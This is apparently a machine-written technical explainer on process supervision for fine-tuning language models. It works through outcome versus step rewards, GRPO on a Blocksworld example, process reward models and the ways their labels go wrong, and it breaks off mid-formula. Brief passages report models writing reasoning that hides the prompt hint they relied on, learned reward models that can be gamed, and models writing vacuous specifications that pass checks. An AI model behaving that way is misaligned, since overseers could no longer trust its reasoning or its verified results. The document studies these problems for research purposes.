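# Rewarding valid reasoning steps and penalising invalid operations when fine-tuning language models

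## Steps, validity and rewards: the basic ideas

Step-level training adjusts a language model using a signal that depends on each step of its working as well as on the final answer. Suppose a model solves an equation in six lines. Its trainers can check the answer and reward or penalise the whole solution, or they can check each line, reward those that follow from what came before, and penalise the one that divides by zero. The second approach needs a checker that can judge a single line of working, which is easy to build for some tasks (arithmetic, chess moves, block puzzles) and hard for most others.

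### What fine-tuning changes

A language model is a very large numerical function that takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It writes by drawing a token from these probabilities, appending it to the text and computing again. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are billions of numbers. Pretraining, the first and very long phase of training, sets them so that the model predicts ordinary text well. Fine-tuning trains the same model further on narrower material. This changes the parameters, and therefore the probabilities, but does not give the model explicit rules.

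Fine-tuning can have a large effect on a model's output. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two models the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors and senators and unrelated web text about plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has been fine-tuned, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

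In supervised fine-tuning, trainers collect good answers and adjust the parameters so that each next token of those answers becomes more probable. The model learns by imitation. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a program or a person or another model scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. Lambert describes the first as a per-token update and the second as tuning on whole responses, and adds that the second also shows the model what to avoid. (Contrastive methods such as direct preference optimisation sit somewhere in between, since they learn from stored pairs of a better and a worse answer.)

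*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, puts the two on a common footing. For a question $q$ and an answer $o$ made of $|o|$ tokens, both kinds of training push the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} c_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}),$$

averaged over many questions and answers. Here $\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $o_t$ after the question and the earlier tokens, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points towards parameters that would make that token more probable. Everything of interest is in the coefficient $c_t$. Supervised fine-tuning sets it to 1 for every token of every example. Reinforcement learning computes it from the reward, so it can be large, small or negative. The answers also come from different places: a fixed collection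 in supervised fine-tuning, the model's own current output in reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic test supplies the reward, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) credits this method with substantial gains in mathematics and programming. The test usually checks only the final result.

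### Steps, and verdicts on them

A model usually writes out some working before its answer. This working is called the trace, and a step is a unit of it that can be judged by itself, such as a line of algebra, a move in a puzzle, or a call to an outside tool. In free prose, the boundaries between steps are a matter of convention. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, note that researchers often split the text at sentences or blank lines, and that the size of a step then varies with the format the model learned in earlier training. Steps are easier to separate in puzzles and tool calls, because each move or call is already a distinct object.

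A step is valid if the rules of the task allow it in the state where the model takes it, and an invalid operation is a step that the rules forbid in that state. The state matters because the same move can be legal now and illegal two moves later.

Outcome supervision trains a model on a verdict about its final answer, while process supervision trains it on verdicts about the individual steps. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) draws this distinction. The verdicts on steps may come from people, a checker (a program that applies fixed rules), or a process reward model (a network trained to score steps).

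At least on hard problems, a correct answer does not reliably indicate that the steps behind it are valid. Drawing on a benchmark called ProcessBench, Lee and Hockenmaier report that invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems.

### Three blocks and four plans

Blocksworld is an old toy problem from research on automated planning, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table, one at a time. It is useful here because its rules are few and completely explicit. In the formal description that Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, use, a state is the set of facts that currently hold, and an action $a$ has three parts: the preconditions that must hold before it, the facts $\mathrm{add}(a)$ that it makes true and the facts $\mathrm{del}(a)$ that it makes false. If the preconditions hold in state $s$, the next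 state is

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

There are four actions. The table follows the domain file that *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) prints in full.

| Action | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is clear, X is on the table, the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
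| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table and clear, the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, Y is clear | X is on Y and clear, Y is no longer clear, the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, X is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds X, Y is clear |

A plain-English prompt in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) defines a block as "clear" if no other block is on top of it and the hand has not picked it up.

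Now take three blocks. C stands on A, while A and B stand on the table. The hand is empty, and the goal is to have A on B. A model, asked for a plan four times, produces these:

| Plan | Steps | First invalid step | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B | None | Yes |
| P2 | Pick up A, stack A on B | Step 1: A is not clear | No |
| P3 | Unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on A | None | No |
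| P4 | Unstack C from A, pick up A, stack A on B | Step 2: the hand is full | No |

P4 is the most instructive mistake. Its first step clears A, so the objection to P2 no longer applies, but the hand still holds C. To catch this, the model or the checker has to keep track of what the previous step did.

A checker finds such errors by simulation. The standard program is VAL. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) says that VAL simulates a plan symbolically, testing the preconditions of each action and whether the goal holds at the end. The same check applies to research problems, which are bigger than this one. The 9,132 tasks generated for *Search, Fail, Recover* have plans of 3 to 39 actions.

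"Valid" means different things for plans and for traces. Planning researchers call a plan valid only if every action is applicable and the plan reaches the goal. A plan that meets only the first condition is "executable", so Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues would call P3 executable but not valid. Trace validity is the share of traces in which a checker finds no invalid step, whether or not the trace reaches the goal. P1 and P3 both pass by that measure, so the group scores 50%.

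### Valid, useful, faithful

P3 obeys every rule but does not reach the goal. Its third step, picking up B, is valid but not useful, because it does nothing to advance the goal. Researchers measure usefulness, which Lee and Hockenmaier call utility, either by checking whether a step belongs to a known solution or by estimating the chance of reaching the right answer from that point on. Validity depends only on the rules and the current state, while usefulness also depends on the goal and usually on what the model is likely to do next.

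Verma and colleagues distinguish "logical coherence", where each state follows from the last by a justifiable rule, from "progressive refinement", where each step carries more information about the target output than the step before. A training method can target one without the other. Their step checks enforce logical coherence, but they state that their method does not ensure progressive refinement, since they accept any plan that reaches the goal, even a roundabout one.

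Faithfulness has two meanings in this literature. Some authors use it for consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is close to validity. The more interesting meaning is about how the written trace relates to the computation inside the model. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) call a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on. They propose testing this by altering a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the trace is weak evidence about how the model reached its answer.

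Faithfulness and validity are separate properties of a reasoning trace. The grading instructions in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) count a trace with a wrong intermediate conclusion as faithful if it truthfully shows a flawed line of reasoning, while a trace of correct steps can be unfaithful. The second case is the more troublesome one for step-level training, and it does occur. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models frequently took their answer from a hint in the prompt and wrote reasoning that never mentioned it. The review also cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written working to get the answer, so the problem is probably worst on easy questions.

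In Blocksworld the plan is itself the answer, so the question is whether any commentary around it reflects how the model chose its moves. When a model writes "A is now clear, so I can pick it up", some internal record of the blocks may have led to the move. Or the model may have chosen the move because plans in its training data tended to continue that way, and added a sentence that doesn't reflect the reason for its choice. VAL would accept the move in either case.

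### What an outcome reward does with the four plans

Suppose that trainers use the four plans for reinforcement learning and pay a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else. The rewards are then 1, 0, 0, 0. An algorithm has to turn them into the coefficients $c_t$, and a widely used choice is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The older method, proximal policy optimisation, normally trains a second network of similar size to estimate how well the model should expect to do. GRPO does without that network and compares each answer with the others in its group. For $G$ answers to the same question, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the group-relative advantage of answer $i$ is

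$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Under outcome supervision every token of answer $i$ gets this one number. (The full objective also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities, and charges the model for drifting away from a reference version of itself.)

For the four plans the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2}{4}} \approx 0.433,$$

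so P1 gets $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each of the others gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. This divides by the group size inside the root, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it. Dividing by one less than the group size gives +1.5 and −0.5, which changes nothing of substance.

P3 followed every rule but built the wrong tower, yet it receives the same −0.58 as P2 and P4, which attempted invalid moves, so the training signal does not distinguish between the two kinds of failure. Worse, P3 and P1 share their first two steps, so the update raises the probability of those steps in P1 and lowers it in P3.

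Averaging over many samples partly fixes this, because good openings become more likely. "Unstack C from A" opens three of the four plans, and its coefficients add up to roughly +0.6 (ignoring the division by length), whereas "pick up A" opens only one and gets −0.58. But averaging cannot separate the third step of P3 from the second step of P4. Each occurs once, in a failed plan, and gets −0.58, though the step in P3 is a detour that the model could undo by putting B down again and the step in P4 is an illegal move.

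If the model had not sampled P1, the three remaining rewards would all be 0. None would differ from the mean, so the group would provide no training signal. This happens with most groups on problems well beyond a model's current ability, even when some of the failed answers follow the rules carefully.

The example also assumes a fairly favourable case for outcome rewards, in which a simulator stops at the first illegal move. A grader that checked only the last line would find "stack A on B" in P2 and P4 and give both full reward. Mathematics graders often work this way. They compare the final number with the answer key, so a solution with a wrong line in the middle can still be rewarded if it ends with the right number.

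These are the faults that step-level training sets out to correct, by attaching verdicts to the places where the plans actually differ.

### Constraints and internalisation

A rule such as "never pick up a covered block" can be imposed as a hard or a soft constraint. A hard constraint makes violations impossible. For example, a program could remove "pick up A" from the model's options for as long as C stands on A. P2 could then never appear. P4 still could, because its first step uncovers A, and blocking it would take a second rule against picking up a block while holding another. P3 would pass both filters. A soft constraint penalises violations during training, for example by subtracting from the reward, but leaves them possible. The hard constraint guarantees that the model's output follows the rule, but it needs the exact rules and the current state every time anyone uses the model. The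 soft constraint needs them only during training, but it gives the model only a tendency to follow the rule. Filtering the output also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so a model behind a perfect filter may have learned nothing about blocks.

A model trained on step verdicts has internalised the rules if it has learned them well enough to apply them to unfamiliar problems without a checker or a reminder. It may instead have learned to produce sequences that resemble the ones that passed. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) examines a version of this question for models fine-tuned on valid plans, and offers two definitions of success. Under the first, the model's internal activity encodes which facts hold in the current state and which actions are valid there. Under the second, the model gives high probability only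 to sequences of valid actions and low probability to sequences that contain an invalid one. A model could meet the first definition but not the second if it held the relevant information but used it poorly when choosing words. A good score on familiar puzzles isn't enough to show that a model has internalised the rules. Emami and colleagues trained models that planned almost perfectly on problems like those in their training data, but still thought it far from obvious that models which had seen only valid plans would recognise an invalid action.

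## Where the verdict on each step comes from

Step-level training needs a verdict on every step, and a training set can hold hundreds of thousands of steps. For Blocksworld, VAL supplies the verdicts. For mathematics in ordinary prose, trainers have to get them from people, repeated sampling or another language model. These sources differ in price and in what they measure, since some verdicts concern whether a step is valid and others estimate the chance of reaching the right answer.

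Most of these verdicts go into training a process reward model (PRM), which can then score new solutions without further labelling. A PRM is usually a language model with a new output layer. It reads a problem and a solution up to step $i$, and returns a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts it to minimise the cross-entropy between these numbers and the labels $y_i$ (1 for a good step, 0 for a bad one) over the $K$ steps of each solution:

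$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\,y_i\log r_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\big].$$

This loss is lowest when $r_i$ equals the average label across all steps the model cannot tell apart. A PRM therefore learns whatever its labels measure, along with their systematic mistakes.

### Human annotators

The best-known human labels come from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the study behind OpenAI's announcement on process supervision. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 solved competition problems from the MATH dataset, writing one step per line, and labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress, and everything else was negative. The scale therefore mixes validity with usefulness. Picking up B in plan P3, which is legal but a detour, would probably be neutral.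 When scoring solutions, the researchers treated neutral steps as positive, which brings the score closer to validity, though treating them as negative made little difference.

Labellers produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After filtering, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained, and these make up the PRM800K dataset. Candidates first labelled 30 test questions, and the researchers admitted only those whose labels matched the researchers' own at least 75% of the time. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, and stopped at the first step they labelled negative. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current process reward model (PRM) rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

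Lightman and colleagues tested the process reward model (PRM) by best-of-n selection. The generator produced many solutions to each problem, the PRM scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct, and the highest-scoring one was selected. They compared this with majority voting and with an outcome reward model, which learns only from whether the final answer is right. On 500 held-out MATH problems with 1,860 candidates each, the PRM's top-scoring solution was correct for 78.2% of problems. The outcome model did slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of candidates. On 234 newer exam questions with 100 candidates each, the PRM reached 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

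The training sets behind those figures were not comparable, because the outcome model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, sampled in a different way. So the researchers also trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers, and process labels again gave better results than outcome labels.

All of this concerns choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues did not train the generator on step rewards and said that doing so was outside the scope of their work. Their result supports using PRMs to judge solutions but is only indirect evidence that training a solver on step rewards would improve its reasoning.

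### ProcessBench and the first wrong step

Best-of-n selection checks only whether the chosen answer is right. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a more direct test, built from 3,400 solutions written by twelve language models. The problems come from GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH, and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A judge must identify the first step that contains an error, or state that there is none.

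Errors after the first don't count, because verdicts on them are often arguable. If a solution computes $x = 2$ where it should have got 3, the next line may be correct algebra on the wrong number. Blocksworld has the same problem, since after P4's illegal second step there is no agreed state of the blocks in which to judge the third.

The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, $2ab/(a+b)$. Here $a$ is the share of faulty solutions in which the judge finds the exact step, and $b$ is the share of clean solutions that it passes. A judge that passes every solution has $a = 0$ and $b = 100\%$, so it scores zero.

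People also find this task hard. Zheng and colleagues hired experts with doctoral-level mathematics, but had to give them reference solutions because they hesitated so much. Three of at most five annotators had to agree on each solution, and the researchers discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly for lack of agreement. Among those that remained, the first three annotators agreed on 95.9% of the error-free GSM8K solutions, but on only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH ones. Human labels on olympiad problems are therefore noisy too, and ProcessBench contains only solutions on which enough annotators agreed.

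### Rollouts

Rollouts replace the labeller with repeated sampling. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They cut a solution off after the step, have a language model finish it $N$ times, and compare the $N$ final answers with the known one. If $k$ match, the soft label is $k/N$. The hard label is 1 if at least one matches, and 0 otherwise. The method needs problems with known answers and a lot of computation. With their $N = 8$, an eight-step solution takes 64 completions.

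The third step of the Blocksworld plan P3 picks up B, which is legal but unhelpful. Suppose a model finishes the plan eight times from there. Twice it puts B down again and moves A onto B, and once it stacks B on C and then A on B. These three completions meet the goal. The other five stack B on A and stop, which does not. The soft label is therefore $3/8 = 0.375$, and the hard label is 1 because at least one completion meets the goal.

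Compare the second step of P4, which picks up A while the hand still holds C. Suppose that the grader reads only the last line, as graders in mathematics commonly do, and that six of the eight completions end with "stack A on B". The soft label is now 0.75, twice that of the legal step, and the hard label is again 1. (A simulator would have given 0, but anyone who has a simulator can judge the step directly.)

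Rollouts can also condemn a correct step. If each completion succeeds with probability $r$, then, as *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) sets out, the chance of a positive hard label is

$$1-(1-r)^N.$$

On a hard problem, $r$ might be 0.05 even after a flawless step. With eight completions, the chance of a positive label is then about 0.34, so the flawless step gets the label "wrong" two times in three.

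Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, put the distinction in general terms. A PRM should evaluate whether the current step is correct. A model trained on rollouts learns to predict future success, which is what reinforcement learning researchers call a value model. This team, at Alibaba's Qwen project, trained PRMs on labels from different sources and tested them both ways:

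| Source of step labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, from Wang and colleagues | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, the Qwen team's own | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A 72-billion-parameter model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model trained on human labels found errors best, even though its dataset was the smallest. The comparison between the Qwen team's rollouts and the model judge is better controlled, because both methods labelled the same solutions.

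The result depends on how difficult the problems are. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on the team's rollout labels scored 74.0, against 68.2 for the one trained on human labels, but on Omni-MATH it scored 19.8 against 44.3. This is probably because solutions to easy problems that reach the right answer seldom contain invalid steps. Zheng and colleagues found wrong steps in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that ended correctly, compared with 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and a still higher share for Omni-MATH. The most extreme result came from the PRM trained on Wang and colleagues' labels, which passed 95.0% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4.0% of the errors, for an F1 of 7.7.

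Best-of-8 selection gives nearly the opposite ranking, though the differences are small and none of the four PRMs beat a plain majority vote (66.2%). Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Best-of-8 counts these solutions as correct, so a lenient PRM that selects them scores higher than a strict PRM that marks them down. Several published PRMs had also drifted towards judging outcomes. Zhang and colleagues found that these PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually holds the answer, in more than 40% of responses.

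### Formal checkers

A formal checker such as VAL avoids this problem because it applies the rules themselves. VAL needs the plan, a file with the domain's rules, and a file with the starting state and goal. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes how VAL identifies the first action whose preconditions fail in an illegal plan. For P4 that is step 2. A sample message in the appendix of Verma and colleagues includes the action, the time and the fact that a precondition was unsatisfied, which is enough to label every step up to the error.

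However, trainers have to read the right part of VAL's output. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) notes that VAL returns an error if an action cannot be executed or if the final state misses the goal. P3 and P4 therefore both fail overall, and only the location of the failure distinguishes the wasteful plan from the illegal one. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* adds its own step-by-step simulation, which distinguishes inapplicable actions from applicable but suboptimal ones.

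Proof assistants can also check each step of a proof written in a formal language. In Lean, a proof is a sequence of tactics, commands that each transform what remains to be proved. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) splits a proof into its tactics and uses Lean's verdict on each as a reward, with no human labels or sampling. Once a tactic fails, all later tactics count as invalid too.

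Such verdicts can also train a PRM. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) labels steps in logic problems with Z3, an automatic solver for logical formulas. The checker it builds on was designed for whole solutions, so the researchers first had to turn each step into a separate inference that Z3 could test. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels grounded in Lean to train a verifier that reads only natural-language proofs. This verifier can judge proofs that Lean cannot check directly, but it is less exact than Lean. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a program checks a step, whereas a PRM predicts the verdict and can be gamed like any other learned reward.

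Checking takes little effort. Most of the effort goes into writing the task down formally, which can introduce errors. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that models can write weak or vacuous specifications that are easy to verify but miss the intended behaviour. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that it return a list, a program that leaves the list unsorted would pass. For most of what people ask language models to do, nobody has written down the rules.

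### Language models as judges

The simplest replacement for a human labeller is a capable language model instructed to mark each step. It works on any text and needs only one reading of the solution, but its reliability varies with the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a 32-billion-parameter model to label the steps of a system that answers questions by searching documents. On 50 trajectories, the researchers' own labels agreed with the model's 84% of the time. They also compared the model's labels with a stronger model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Kappa was 0.82 for answer steps, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps. Reasoning steps were labelled on whether they gave "new useful information", so the last figure is evidence about usefulness more than validity. They also made up only a tenth of the steps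 in that comparison.

A generative PRM writes a critique before each verdict, whereas an ordinary PRM outputs only a number. *GPRM* (2026) trains such a model to analyse one step at a time, end with a marker for correct or incorrect, and add that verdict to the history it reads when it judges the next step. The model can then take an earlier error into account when it judges a step that relies on it. The drawback is that the model has to generate extra text for every solution. Most models of this type also still learn from step labels that came from people, rollouts or a stronger model.

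Three methods published in 2026 try to do without step labels. The most radical is that of Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, who use neither step labels nor correct answers. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and read off the probability that an ordinary language model gives to each sign. For a solution of $T$ steps, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

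$$S(j)=\log p_j^-+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+,$$

and for "no error" it is the sum of all the $\log p_t^+$.

Suppose that for P4 the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 to a plus sign after steps 1, 2 and 3. The probability that the first error is at step 1 is 0.1. For step 2 it is $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, and for step 3 it is $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \approx 0.11$. The probability of no error is about 0.25. The most likely outcome is a first error at step 2, which is correct.

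On its own, this is just another way to prompt a judge. Gadetsky and colleagues improve on it by scoring many solutions in one long text, so that the candidate labels on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. They then use reinforcement learning to train a PRM to propose labels with a high joint score. Giving every solution the same label can produce a spuriously high score, which they had to correct for. The trained PRM beat the same model used as a judge on all four parts of ProcessBench, scoring 58.3 against 49.8 on GSM8K and 39.8 against 26.6 on Omni-MATH. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 chips, compared with 4.25 hours for a supervised PRM. The method can only draw out judgements that the language model already makes, at least implicitly, so it would not correct a shared misconception.

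Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, do use the correct answer $A$, but avoid the rollouts. For each step $s_i$ of a solution to question $q$ they compute

$$\log\frac{p(A\mid q,s_i)}{p(A\mid q)}-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde A_m\mid q,s_i)}{p(\tilde A_m\mid q)},$$

where $\tilde A_1,\dots,\tilde A_M$ are plausible wrong answers. If a step doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of each wrong one, its reward is $2\log 2\approx 1.39$.

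Labelling this way took 84% less time than rollouts and generated 98% fewer tokens. The resulting PRM scored 34.6 on ProcessBench, against 27.7 with rollout labels from the same model. A more compute-intensive rollout method, which also rewards the change in success rate from one step to the next, reached 36.6. Rewards for early steps were noisy because the model was still far from an answer, and using rollouts for the opening step raised the score to 36.8. Like rollouts, the formula measures how useful a step is for reaching the answer, so an invalid step that makes the right answer more likely still earns a high reward. In *P2S*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to general question answering. They reward a step for making the rest of a reference chain of reasoning more probable, and the model writes that chain itself after seeing the correct answer.

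The strongest of these results comes from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), which introduces TIPS, a method for training a generative judge. The judge reads a solution, writes a critique, labels every step and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. The reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to the entire response. The step labels receive no reward of their own, but they improve because a critique that finds the faulty step tends to lead to the right overall verdict.

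Training on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong raised a 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. The gain depends on the model writing a critique as well as the labels. In a test on a sister model, training with the critique added 13.9 points, while training a version that wrote only the labels added 0.7.

Fan and colleagues support this with a bound from information theory. Let $Z$ be the critique, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome, and $R$ the model's internal representation of the solution before it writes anything. Then

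$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The left side is the information the critique carries about the steps. The bound is high when the outcome is hard to guess at a glance (a large first term), the judge rarely gets it wrong (a small error rate $P_e$, and so a small second term), and the step labels nearly determine the outcome (a small third term). The last condition is doubtful for olympiad problems, since 259 of the 759 faulty solutions in ProcessBench's Omni-MATH portion still end in the right answer. The trained judge still scores 80.0 on that portion, so the bound explains only part of its success.

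The method fails where one would expect from the bound. One weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly became better at predicting outcomes, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then declined, apparently because it had learned a shortcut to the overall verdict. Gains were smaller on tool-using tasks, probably because these often fail through a missing action, which leaves no invalid step to find. On these tasks, the same 4-billion-parameter model improved from 43.7% to 49.1% at locating the first error.

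The scores below for the prompted models and GenPRM come from Fan and colleagues' comparison. The score for Gadetsky and colleagues' approach is the mean of their four results.

| Judge | What it learned step-judging from | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, prompted | No specific training | 87.9 |
| TIPS, 4B (Fan and colleagues) | Right or wrong outcomes | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted | No specific training | 79.4 |
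| Claude 4.7 Opus, prompted | No specific training | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (Zhang and colleagues) | Rollouts and a model judge | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-32B | Rollouts and a stronger model | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K | Human labels | 56.5 |
| Unsupervised PRM, 14B (Gadetsky and colleagues) | A language model's own probabilities | 48.4 |
| Contrastive mutual information, 4B (Lee and colleagues) | Answer probabilities | 34.6 |

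The underlying models differ in size and age, so the table can't be used to rank the sources of labels. However, a reasoning model from 2024, given only a prompt, outscores every specially trained judge in these comparisons. The prompted models are not the newest, so prompting can probably do better.

### How label noise carries over into training

Random and systematic labelling errors affect a PRM differently. If a labeller flips one verdict in ten at random, the average label falls to 0.9 for good steps and rises to 0.1 for bad ones. Good steps still score higher, and more data helps the PRM separate them from bad ones. Errors in rollout labels are systematic because they depend on $r$, the completer's chance of success from that step. A PRM that perfectly fits hard labels from $N$ rollouts will output $1-(1-r)^N$, the chance that at least one rollout succeeds, so more data improves its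 prediction of that chance rather than of whether the step is valid.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds that rollout labels are also highly sensitive to which model completes the solution, and corrects for the overestimates that arise when that model reflects on its work. A model that notices and repairs a mistake makes the mistaken step look good, so a more capable model can produce worse labels in this respect.

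Filtering the rollout labels helps. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where rollouts and a model judge agreed on the location of the error. About 40% survived, and a PRM trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. *SCAN* (2025) estimates how far to trust each rollout label and adjusts the training accordingly. But when Fan and colleagues applied it to a newer 4-billion-parameter model, the trained model scored 61.7, slightly below the 63.8 it reached with prompting alone.

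It is less clear how to label steps from which only one or two completions succeed. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* identifies these as the least reliable positive labels. Yet Zhang and colleagues' PRMs got worse each time they raised the threshold, which turned such steps into negatives. Both findings can hold if many of these steps are valid moves in hard problems. Relabelling them as errors would then add more noise than it removed, and discarding them might be safer. In the Qwen experiments, hard labels worked better than soft ones, but only after filtering. Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving a correct step a soft label below 1 makes it harder for the PRM to learn to separate correct steps from incorrect ones.

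How much this matters depends on the use. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports very low ProcessBench scores for a PRM trained on pseudo-labels, and concludes that real step annotation remains particularly important for locating errors. But Gadetsky and colleagues found that their unsupervised PRM picked answers as well as a supervised one in best-of-8 selection (60.1% against 60.0%), and argue that accuracy on such benchmarks doesn't fully measure a PRM's value. That argument is fair when only the answer counts, but less reassuring when the aim is valid steps, because a solver trained on a PRM's scores also learns its errors. In the Blocksworld example, the rollout labels were 0.375 for the legal detour and 0.75 for the illegal pick-up, so training on them would push the solver towards the illegal move.

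## Fine-tuning on good and bad steps: supervised and contrastive methods

Once the steps are labelled valid or invalid, trainers use the labels to update the model's parameters. The simplest way is to train the model to imitate only the valid steps. Contrastive methods also use the invalid steps, making them less probable than a better alternative. Both approaches can use stored steps, so they need less compute than reinforcement learning on newly generated output.

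### Imitating valid steps

Imitation is supervised fine-tuning on solutions whose steps have passed a check. The trainers discard everything else.

An example from Blocksworld shows the weakness of this. Suppose the model has just written "unstack C from A". It now gives probability 0.4 to "put down C", 0.4 to "pick up A" (illegal, because the hand is full) and 0.2 to everything else. Training on plan P1 raises "put down C" to, for example, 0.7. The other probabilities must shrink because the total is 1, but nothing singles out the illegal move. If they shrink in proportion, "pick up A" ends at 0.2, still twice as likely as all the remaining alternatives together. *TPO* (2024), which introduces a method for learning from trees of ranked solutions, makes the same point in general terms, that positive examples alone do not stop a model from producing wrong lines of reasoning.

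Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, measured how much models improve by imitating more synthetic solutions. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH, and fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on increasing amounts of this data. With $D$ examples, the error rate fell roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, so doubling the data removes about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

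Correct solutions that the fine-tuned model had written itself were about twice as data-efficient, apparently because the model could fit them more easily. But solutions counted as correct if only their final answer was right, so some contained wrong or irrelevant steps. When the researchers kept adding self-written solutions to a fixed set of problems, accuracy could level off or even fall, which they attribute to the model learning the faulty steps along with the good ones. A step checker would remove the faulty steps from the data, but the model still wouldn't learn which steps to avoid.

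### Lowering the probability of bad steps

Unlikelihood training is the most direct way to use a bad step. Trainers mark the offending tokens, and each marked token adds

$$-\log(1-p)$$

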